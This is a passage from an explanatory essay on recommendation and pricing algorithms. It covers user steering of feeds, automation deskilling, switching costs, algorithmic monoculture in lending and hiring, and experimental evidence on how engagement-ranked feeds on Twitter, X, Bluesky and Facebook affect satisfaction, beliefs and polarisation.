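The method depends on impulse fading faster than value. When Agarwal and colleagues made the two fade at the same rate, the method could no longer distinguish them. Their model also excludes long-term addiction, in which a person may keep coming back for years to something they wish they could give up. This is a serious gap because critics worry most about users with such addictions.

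The approach also faces practical obstacles. One of the tests used about a million visits by a single simulated user, and someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to make that many. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike. Their proof also assumes that what the feed shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, but real feeds learn from that history. And a company that rewarded its software for return visits would create a new proxy, which moreish sessions could raise if their pull was strong enough.

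### Steering the algorithm by refusing to engage

Users might also correct the algorithm themselves. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) studies a user whose reflective self decides whether to start watching a video and whose impulsive self decides how long to continue. She can teach the algorithm what she wants by declining videos that tempt her, but she loses whatever enjoyment they would have given her.

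A user can change what a platform recommends by declining videos, but only if she declines often enough. If gossip videos keep her watching for 60 minutes and language lessons for 20, she must accept gossip less than a third of the time. Otherwise gossip still brings the platform more minutes on average, and the platform will keep recommending it.

Other users can make this harder. If most of them like gossip, the algorithm starts by assuming that she does too, and she has to give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead:

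number of recommendations ahead > r(lesson) / (r(lesson) − r(gossip))

Here r is the reward she gets from each. If a lesson is worth 10 to her and gossip 2, she needs to look only 1.25 recommendations ahead. If gossip is worth 8, she needs to look 5 ahead. A user who doesn't look that far ahead gives in and watches the gossip. She needs the most patience when the tempting content is almost as good as the alternative, which is also when she loses least by giving in.

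A button that lets her signal disinterest reduces the burden, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If pressing it lowers her utility by 0.5 in the second case, the requirement falls from 5 recommendations to about 3.9. The button works because it lets her tell the algorithm something without giving up the video, and the small nuisance makes the signal believable, since people who wanted gossip would have no reason to put up with it.

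Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm accurately models their strategy. A person who doesn't know why a video appeared can't easily work out what declining it would teach the system. The approach also requires the most effort from people with the least self-control or patience, the people the two-selves model was meant to describe.

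## The view that dependence is the greater danger

People who worry most about dependence accept that pursuing profit can conflict with what is good for users. They argue that an algorithm with the wrong goal does limited harm as long as its users can notice the problem and leave, so they consider losing that ability a greater danger than the wrong goal.

Suppose the headphone shop's software charges $60 instead of $70, which costs the shop $200 a week in profit. The shop loses $600 if a manager spots the mistake after three weeks, and $20,800 if nobody spots it for two years. Halving the weekly loss would save half of the $20,800, but catching the mistake after three weeks would save 97% of it.

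Users have a similar safeguard if they stop visiting an app once visits are no longer worthwhile, as they do in the two-selves model. They lose this safeguard if they can't do without the app.

The argument has less force where the harm happens all at once. A family wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house even if the bank fixes its software a week later. The argument also depends on whoever notices the problem wanting to fix it. A company that sells advertising by the minute may be able to replace its app's ranking software but have no reason to, in which case only the users' ability to leave protects them.

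### How people lose the skill to take over

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how the operators of automated plants lose the ability to step in. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the system but must take over when it fails.

Skills fade without practice. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overcorrect, so it swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when skill matters most, because operators take over only when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by running it. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors lack that experience.

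People are also bad at monitoring software. Even a motivated person can't pay attention to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when it breaks. Bainbridge calls choosing which of the software's decisions to reject "an impossible task" for staff, who have no sound basis for the choice if the company installed the software because it makes better decisions than they do.

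Her examples come from industrial plants and aircraft, where an operator may have seconds to react. A hotel manager who takes back control of room rates has hours or days. Slow reactions therefore matter less in pricing than lost knowledge, such as how far bookings fall when rates rise during a trade fair. A later section covers how much skill companies have lost.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Practice costs money if the software usually does better. If the headphone shop's manager sets the price for five weeks a year and earns $100 a week less than the software would, the practice costs $500 a year. That is worthwhile if it saves the shop from spending more than two and a half weeks a year on a price that loses $200 a week. Bainbridge thought that operators of the most reliable systems might need the most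 training, because they get the least practice. That makes sense for a nuclear reactor, but a shop whose software almost never fails could reasonably accept the risk.

### Why leaving gets more expensive

In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) traces switching costs to investments that a buyer makes in dealing with one seller and would have to repeat with another. For pricing software, these might include cleaning up sales records, connecting the software to the booking system and training staff.

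Suppose a hotel rents its pricing software for $1,000 a month, and switching to an equally good product with the same fee would cost it a one-time $12,000. If the hotel plans two years ahead, its supplier can raise the fee to almost $1,500 before switching becomes worthwhile, because an extra $500 a month comes to $12,000 over 24 months.

The hotel may get this money back in advance. Suppliers that expect to overcharge it by $12,000 later should be willing to offer discounts of up to $12,000 to win its business now. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain that this early competition fully offsets the later overcharging in the simplest models, but argue that it usually offsets less. Suppliers may spend the money on marketing instead of discounts, or concentrate on their existing customers and stop competing hard for each other's. In most theoretical models, switching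 costs raise sellers' profits, and a few laboratory experiments support this, but Klemperer acknowledged that there was little convincing evidence from real markets.

An early discount also covers only the switching costs that people foresaw. Each year the hotel may store more of its booking history in the supplier's format, connect another program, or sign a contract with a higher exit fee. If leaving now costs $36,000, then by the same calculation the supplier can charge almost $2,500 a month.

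Lock-in also weakens the optimists' argument from repeat business, because a supplier whose customers can't easily leave risks less by selling a bad product or charging a high price.

How hard it is to leave a social network depends on other people. Each user may be willing to move only if their friends do, so many dissatisfied people can stay, each waiting for the others. Farrell and Klemperer point out that early choices can bind later users in this way even without a contract.

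### What managers stop seeing, and what they budget for

An organisation that keeps its skills and its freedom to switch may still miss the problem, because managers see only what the system measures. Bainbridge observed that plant operators notice abnormal changes in the variables they use for their own task, but may miss changes in other variables. She also warned that automatic controls can hide a failure by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

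Pricing software could do the same. Suppose a hotel sells 100 rooms a night at $100. Some regular guests stop coming, and the software raises the price to $125 because the remaining guests will pay it. The hotel now sells 80 rooms a night, but its revenue is still $10,000. A manager who sees only revenue would not notice that a fifth of the bookings have gone. The booking site in Kaye's simulation could miss the harm to its guests for the same reason.

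Once a company budgets for the revenue its software brings in, the software can become hard to restrain. Suppose a hotel group has sales of $50 million, $2 million of it from its pricing software, and budgets for the same amounts next year. If stopping the software from raising rates during floods and storms would cost $500,000, a director who wants to do so has to find that money elsewhere or miss the target. The budget doesn't count the goodwill of stranded guests. Before the group bought the software, it could keep rates down in a storm and still meet its target, because the target didn't include the extra revenue.

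Facebook's experiment with its quality terms shows that the timing can be awkward, because restoring them early would have reduced impressions long before any benefit appeared. Still, budget pressure is probably the easiest of these forms of dependence to reverse, if senior managers want to, because a board can lower a revenue target in one meeting, while rebuilding a lost skill may take years.

### When every lender uses the same system

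Dependence can also spread beyond single organisations, across a market, when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or similar ones. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who would repay a loan. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse such a person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they share one system, the chance is 10%.

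| Lenders that wrongly refuse the applicant | Independent errors | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 90% |
| One | 24.3% | 0% |
| Two | 2.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% |

Among 100,000 good applicants, every lender refuses the same 100 people if the lenders' errors are independent, and the same 10,000 if they share a system. Each lender's error rate is 10% either way, so no lender could find the difference in its own records. With the shared system, fewer people are refused at least once (10% against 27.1%), but those who are refused gain nothing by noticing and leaving, because they have no other lender to go to.

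Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this effect by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate that independent errors would produce. In the lender example the ratio is 100. In their experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally had a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples, although their accuracy was nearly identical. Results were mixed for models adapted from a shared large general-purpose model. In tests on photographs, these models failed the same individuals less often than models built separately from scratch.

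*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million real job applications that pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games, screened for 156 employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than chance would produce. Employers rarely consider applicants whom pymetrics doesn't recommend. In a simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

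A likely reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor result can count against them many times. The researchers also examined 83,000 fictitious applications that an earlier team had sent to 108 large American firms, and found that the pattern of rejections was consistent with firms deciding independently. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier team studied only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers instead of software recommendations.

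The pymetrics results are also less extreme than the lender example. Only 42 models served more than one employer. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. The data can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a more basic objection. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without however the firms rank them, so a shared algorithm changes only who those ten are. The result differs in the lender example because each lender accepts everyone above a fixed cut-off, so lenders with independent errors lend to more people in total. A fixed cut-off seems more realistic for loans than for jobs, since a bank that finds another good borrower can often lend more, while a firm with one vacancy can hire only one person.

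### How a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture wastes information. Raghavan helped develop this objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), written with Jon Kleinberg, another of the researchers behind the two-selves model. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

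The table shows one case of their model, with invented numbers. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a recruiter 2 times less likely to produce a ranking, and the algorithm 2.2 times less likely. A recruiter therefore ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%.

| Rankings used | Average value of firm A's hire | Average value of firm B's hire |
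|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| A uses the algorithm, B its own recruiter | 64.1 | 61.4 |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.9 | 61.9 |

If both firms start with recruiters, A gains by adopting the algorithm (64.1 against 62.1). B then gains by adopting it too (61.9 against 61.4). Both end up slightly worse off than when they started.

Two firms that share a hiring algorithm both miss the best candidate 12.4% of the time, compared with 11.6% when they use their own, less accurate recruiters. This happens because the second firm to choose takes the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes in it. A separate recruiter would assess the remaining candidates independently.

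Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors don't meet these conditions. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the recruiters leaves both firms better off.

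Noticing the problem doesn't solve it. Either firm would do worse if it alone went back to its recruiter, so both would have to go back together.

The losses in known examples are small. The loss in the table is about 0.2%, and Kleinberg and Raghavan report one of about 4% and another in which average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the loss for any number of firms (this Kleinberg is Robert, not Jon). If every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, and no candidate has a negative value, the firms always get at least half of the best achievable total. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos call this "rather reassuring", although it still allows a loss of up to half.

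One remedy is to combine many different algorithms into a single ranking. Hedden and Raghavan show that this can match or beat separate algorithms, but they doubt that it is practical. Algorithms from different suppliers may still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes the exact figures uncertain. A lender that replaces one AI model with another could still refuse many of the same people.

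### Why depending on electricity is different

Sceptics reply that firms have always depended on things they can't check or replace by themselves. A bakery doesn't generate its own electricity and may not understand its own tax return. It doesn't need to train its bakers in accountancy as a precaution, because specialists do these jobs better and more cheaply. Pricing software may likewise set prices better and more cheaply than the firm could.

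The comparison is fair, but it depends on features that some algorithms lack. Everyone notices when the power fails and the oven goes cold, but a price that is 15% too high looks like any other price. For this reason, Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Electricity suppliers and accountants are also easier to replace than the supplier of a pricing algorithm. An oven works with any supplier's electricity. Accountants follow common rules, so a new one can read the old one's books and an outside auditor can check them. A hotel that leaves its pricing supplier may lose the history behind its prices, and may never have had an explanation of them that another supplier could use.

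When a bakery hires an accountant, it gives up a skill that thousands of other people practise every day. But if every hotel lets software set its rates, the whole industry may lose the people who could have set them instead.

These are differences of degree. Software that sets prices 1% below the cheapest rival's is not much harder to check or replace than an electricity supply, while a system that learns its own pricing strategy is harder on both counts. Depending on electricity also carries a risk, because a grid failure affects everyone at once. Hospitals prepare for this by keeping and testing generators. A hotel could similarly keep a list of fixed room rates and use it for a day every few months to make sure it still worked.

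## Do feeds ranked for engagement show people what they want?

Optimists argue that engagement ranking must mostly show people what they want, because users would otherwise leave. Critics claim that users dislike the posts, that the feed harms users, or that it harms society. Each of these claims can be true without the others. Someone may enjoy every video but lose sleep watching them, or dislike reading about a war but be better informed for it. A feed could satisfy all its users and still harm society by rewarding politicians for insulting each other.

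The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can ask people whether they dislike a post. Harm to users is harder to detect, because it includes false beliefs, poor sleep and time that people later regret spending. Harm to society may not show up in any single user.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They used a browser extension to collect the ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had put at the top of each person's feed, and they also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each post, whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

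The newest posts serve as a baseline. People who follow angry accounts will find anger in both the newest posts and the ranked ones, so any difference between the two sets comes from the algorithm and not from their choice of accounts.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's posts 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than the newest posts. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary. If these ratings followed a bell curve, a post from the algorithm would be rated higher than one of the newest posts about 52% of the time. For political posts, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 SD lower, so by the same calculation they would be rated higher only about 45% of the time.

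Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. So a ranked feed can hold people's attention better than a chronological one while choosing political posts they like less.

Those political posts also expressed much more anger (0.75 SD). Across all posts, those the algorithm selected expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because a platform that relies on people returning has a reason to please them. This is close to the optimists' argument from repeat business. Readers did feel slightly happier (0.12 SD), but they also felt angrier (0.27 SD).

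The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each rated about twenty posts at one point in time. The baseline also reflects some of the algorithm's influence, since people often follow accounts it has shown them. That could make the algorithm's effect look smaller than it is.

In data that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, about half of the posts in X's algorithmic feed in the summer of 2023 were political. Milli and colleagues' results on non-political posts give critics little support.

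### What happens when a feed follows people's answers

If people dislike some of what they engage with, a platform could rank posts by what they say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the posts they had collected. They scored each post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts.

The new feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed was also less partisan, mainly because it dropped posts by the reader's opponents. Readers' feelings about the two sides were no better than with Twitter's ranking.

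This may overstate the problem, because the researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. Readers might welcome civil posts from their opponents if the pool contained any. When the researchers changed the rule to rank hostile posts below others in a tie, hostility fell and the feed didn't shift towards the reader's own side.

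The survey method may also narrow the feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults' news feeds, participants distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed should prioritise. They also judged their feeds as a whole, weighing the balance and diversity of views. A person could say no to each post from the other party and still want a feed that includes some, and a survey that asks about one post at a time would not detect this preference.

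### How X's choices compare with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people's values instead of their reactions to posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X answered questions about 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and the security of society. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the users' feeds.

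The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with how those values ranked in posts from accounts the person followed, posts they engaged with and posts they were likely to see. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Users' values had a moderate positive correlation with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but a weak negative correlation with the values the algorithm promoted (−0.15).

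| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, argue with those too, and so on.

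Epstein and colleagues present this as a theory that still needs a causal test. Their data are thin, covering only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65 of them. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which goes further than the paper does. The table supports that claim only for Democrats' replies, and only weakly.

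A repeat of the study again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04). One reason for the difference may be that the algorithm favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability, which would suit people who put tradition first.

Participants overestimated how well their feeds fitted their values. Both parties believed the match was positive, but it was negative in the main study. Asking people whether their feed reflects their values may therefore miss a mismatch.

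X has since changed how it weights replies, and nobody has yet repeated the study on the new system.

A mismatch in values also doesn't prove that people dislike the posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users choose which values their feeds should promote, and found that the resulting order was unrelated to the engagement ranking. The two rankings clearly have different targets, but someone who chooses a feed full of posts promoting caring and nature might find it dull within a week. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein himself told 404 Media that feeds built around users' values could become echo chambers, which he called "a very scary and dark reality".

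### Three feeds on Bluesky

The studies of Twitter and X compared posts but didn't change what people saw from day to day. An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets anyone build a feed, did. As Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes, William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly gave each participant one of three feeds:

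- The engagement feed favoured posts that people were likely to engage with, as the feeds on X and Meta's platforms do.
- The chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- The "diversified extremity" feed demoted people who post extremely often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election increase for political posts alone at 57.3%. People with the engagement feed also came to believe that their network was more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share significantly more or less than people with the other feeds.

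The diversified feed showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and its users judged more accurately how acceptable other people found toxic posts. After the election, they said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Their answers are some of the best evidence against the idea that people prefer engagement ranking, because participants had used their feeds for weeks before they were asked.

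Some of the other results are less informative than they look. Kellogg Insight describes the diversified feed as making no decisions about content, but Northwestern University says it reduced the chance of toxic posts appearing. If so, the fall in toxicity is partly built into the design. A referee made a similar point about the original plan in the reviews published with *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. The referee wrote that measuring what a feed displays mainly checks that the algorithm works as intended, and that the real findings are the effects on beliefs and behaviour.

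The two university accounts also differ on what users of the engagement feed got wrong. According to Northwestern University, users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. According to Kellogg Insight, users thought others were less tolerant of toxic posts than they were, which is the opposite mistake. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with Northwestern University's remark that the direction of the error surprised the researchers. Brady suggests that users saw toxic posts draw angry objections and concluded that their network disapproved.

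Another referee warned that the planned study, then of 1,600 people, was too small to detect effects on attitudes as small as those earlier field experiments had typically reported. The researchers later enlarged it, but a finding of no significant change in behaviour does not rule out a small one. The plan also required participants to log in at least twice a day, so staying on Bluesky would be weak evidence that they liked the feed. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a more politically mixed platform.

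### When people like a feed that misleads them

A feed can please its users and still leave them worse informed. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested this with short feeds they made themselves. First, about 500 Americans voted on 72 posts that argued for or against six claims. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

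Another 1,000 people stated how strongly they believed each claim on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts about it, and stated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five ways of choosing the posts:

- Random choice.
- Total engagement, which counts upvotes and downvotes together.
- Personalised engagement, which counts upvotes from people with the reader's own political leaning.
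- Bridging, which favours posts with balanced support from liberals and conservatives.
- "Intelligence-based" ranking, which favours posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side passed over.

Burton and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy separately, because people can come to agree on something false. For a forecast, they calculated:

collective error = (truth − average belief)²

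Suppose one person puts the chance of an event at 20 and another puts it at 80. The truth is 100 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it doesn't happen, their average belief is 50 and their collective error, the square of the distance between that average and the truth, is 2,500. If a feed moves both of them to 60, they agree completely, but their collective error rises to 3,600.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* compared five feeds and found that the personalised engagement feed left people with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs. Yet participants viewed its posts favourably and rated them more "insightful". The bridging feed increased agreement on some topics, and the intelligence-based feed improved accuracy on some.

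This is a problem for reformers as well as platforms. Participants in the first stage had to vote deliberately, and were told that an upvote meant they agreed with a post or thought more people should see it, so their votes were closer to survey answers than to reflexive clicks. The worst feed therefore showed people posts that others like them had openly approved, and it did more damage than the feed that also counted downvotes. Ranking posts by considered approval instead of clicks might make users more satisfied without making them better informed.

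The experiment is small in other ways. Each feed had three posts, people saw it once, and only three forecasts had a right answer. The researchers compared many overlapping groups drawn from about 200 people per feed and didn't run standard significance tests, so it's hard to tell how well the results would hold for new participants. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) also reports that the effects varied greatly by topic.

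### Using a feed more than one wants to

People can also like every post they see and still regret the time they spent scrolling. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, some of whom could set limits on their own future screen time. Those participants used their phones substantially less, which suggests a lack of self-control, because people with perfect self-control would have little use for such limits. When the researchers paid people to use social media less for a while, the reduction partly outlasted the payments, which suggests that use is a habit.

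Allcott and colleagues used a model fitted to these results to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If that share of each session were overrun, the user in the earlier two-selves example would watch for 29 minutes instead of 20, and the session would be worth 8.2 to her instead of 10. Her loss would be far smaller than in that example's worst case. But the estimate is an average, so some people may lose much more.

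Other people's use of an app matters too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) offered college students money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if other students kept using them. By the usual measure of consumer surplus, both apps were worth a good deal to them.

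But the same students would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Being the only one without TikTok was therefore $87 worse for them than nobody having it ($59 + $28), so much of the $59 was compensation for being left out. When people stay on an app to avoid being left out, a company can learn almost nothing from their continued use about whether they are glad the app exists.

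These results weaken the argument from revealed preference more than the surveys of individual posts do, because the students backed their answers with money. But they don't show that engagement ranking is the cause, because both studies concern whole apps, including notifications, messages and friends. Students might feel just as trapped by an app with a chronological feed. College students also probably worry more than most people about missing what their friends are doing.

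Evidence on how the ranking itself affects well-being is less alarming. When Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on or off for users for seven weeks in 2023, life satisfaction didn't change significantly in either direction. A general question about life satisfaction may miss the effect of a few lost hours of sleep, but it should have detected severe harm if that were common.

### Do feeds change political attitudes?

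The largest tests of whether feeds affect political attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content, but their attitudes and their hostility towards the other party barely changed.

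The chronological feed also showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, so in that respect Meta's algorithm served its users better.

For several years this was the best evidence that feed algorithms affect politics less than people fear. The experiment on X suggests another explanation. Gauthier and colleagues recruited 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023 and randomly assigned them to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the algorithm was new to them. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

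| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. Of the people who were switched to the algorithm, 25.2% came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. As on Facebook and Instagram, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions, even though this part of the experiment had three times as many participants.

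The reason seems to be the accounts that people follow. People given the algorithm began to follow more of the conservative activists whose posts it promoted. Those who had used it for years had presumably made such choices long ago, and they continued to see the same accounts after switching to a chronological feed. The Meta experiment may therefore have measured the effect of removing the algorithm, but not the effects it had already had.

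This explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen X's chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and may have differed in other ways that affected how they reacted. The result also comes from one platform, at one time, under one owner. Whether a shift towards conservative opinions is harmful depends on one's politics. A less partisan concern is that a company's ranking can move users' opinions towards whatever views its algorithm promotes, without their noticing.

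Milli and colleagues' participants felt worse about their opponents after reading the algorithm's posts, while the studies that measured hostility between parties found no effect. The difference may be because Milli's participants were reacting to a post they had just read, and such reactions may fade. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) argues that switching to a chronological feed changes too many things at once to have a clear effect. It describes an experiment that instead targeted posts expressing hostility or antidemocratic views. About 1,200 X users took part for ten days during the 2024 election, and those who saw such posts lower in their feeds felt more warmly towards the other party, according to Stanford University (2025). So the content of a feed can affect hostility, at least briefly, though nobody has shown that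 X's own algorithm makes it much worse than a chronological feed would.

### What would settle the three claims

Surveys and behaviour give conflicting evidence about whether users dislike the posts, so a good test would use both. A platform could randomly give people an engagement feed or a feed ranked by their stated preferences, swap the two after three months, and then make everyone choose one to keep. Users' current choices are weak evidence of what they prefer, because X shows the algorithmic feed by default. If most people who had tried both kept the engagement feed and rated a whole week of it more highly, critics would have to give up the claim that users dislike it. They could still be right about political posts, which the platform would need to analyse separately.

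To test for harm to users, researchers would have to change the ranking and leave the rest of the app alone. They could measure sleep, regret and the accuracy of beliefs about questions with known answers. The effects are likely to be small, which calls for a large experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two feeds at the usual threshold:

people needed per feed ≈ 15.7 / (difference in SD)²

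Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD requires about 1,600 people per feed, and detecting a difference of 0.05 SD requires about 6,300. The experiment should run for more than a year, since Facebook's test of its quality terms took two years to show that users had become less active. Some groups of friends should change feeds together, to show how much of the harm comes from being the only one to leave. A later section covers a six-month test of alternative rankings with more than 9,000 people, which is large enough to detect most of these effects but too short to detect the slowest ones.

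Harm to society is the hardest to test, because an experiment on individual users leaves everyone else's posts unchanged. If engagement ranking rewards outrage, politicians and news outlets will post more of it, and people with chronological feeds will read it too. Comparing users with ranked feeds to users with chronological ones would then miss the harm. A platform could instead change the ranking for whole countries at different times and measure what people write as well as what they read. But twenty countries would give only twenty comparisons, and elections or wars could easily hide the effect. Tracking new users from the day they join would be easier, since they haven't yet chosen whom to follow, and it would show whether the lasting effects on X also appear on other platforms.

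## Can feeds be redesigned to serve users better?

A platform that wants to improve its feed can change the weights in its ranking score, add a prediction of something other than engagement, or stop using certain data. Companies have tried the first two, and European regulators now want TikTok to try the third.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over videos and articles that people viewed passively. To do this, it gave more weight to predicted comments and reshares. A like was worth 1 point, a plain reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30, according to company documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021.

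But people also write long comments when they are arguing, so the new proxy was just as easy to exploit as the old one. According to the same documents, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people.

The change had little measurable benefit for users. Cunningham and colleagues report that it increased the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. If 30% of users had given that rating before, 30.15% would afterwards. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In 2021 Facebook stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

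### Adding signals other than engagement

Other redesigns add information that engagement doesn't provide. A platform can score each item's quality, ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, or count how often people press buttons such as "see less like this". The score then has extra terms:

score = engagement terms + w(quality) × quality + w(survey) × P(user says it was worth their time)

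In the first section's example, with a reply weight of 5, the political taunt scored 0.48, the holiday photo 0.40 and the local news article 0.25. Suppose the probabilities that the user would call each post worth their time are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, respectively. If the feed multiplies each probability by a survey weight and adds the result to the post's score, the photo ranks first when the weight is above 0.2. Above about 0.77, the article also ranks above the taunt.

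Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. Because few users answer them, software has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in answers. Even so, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

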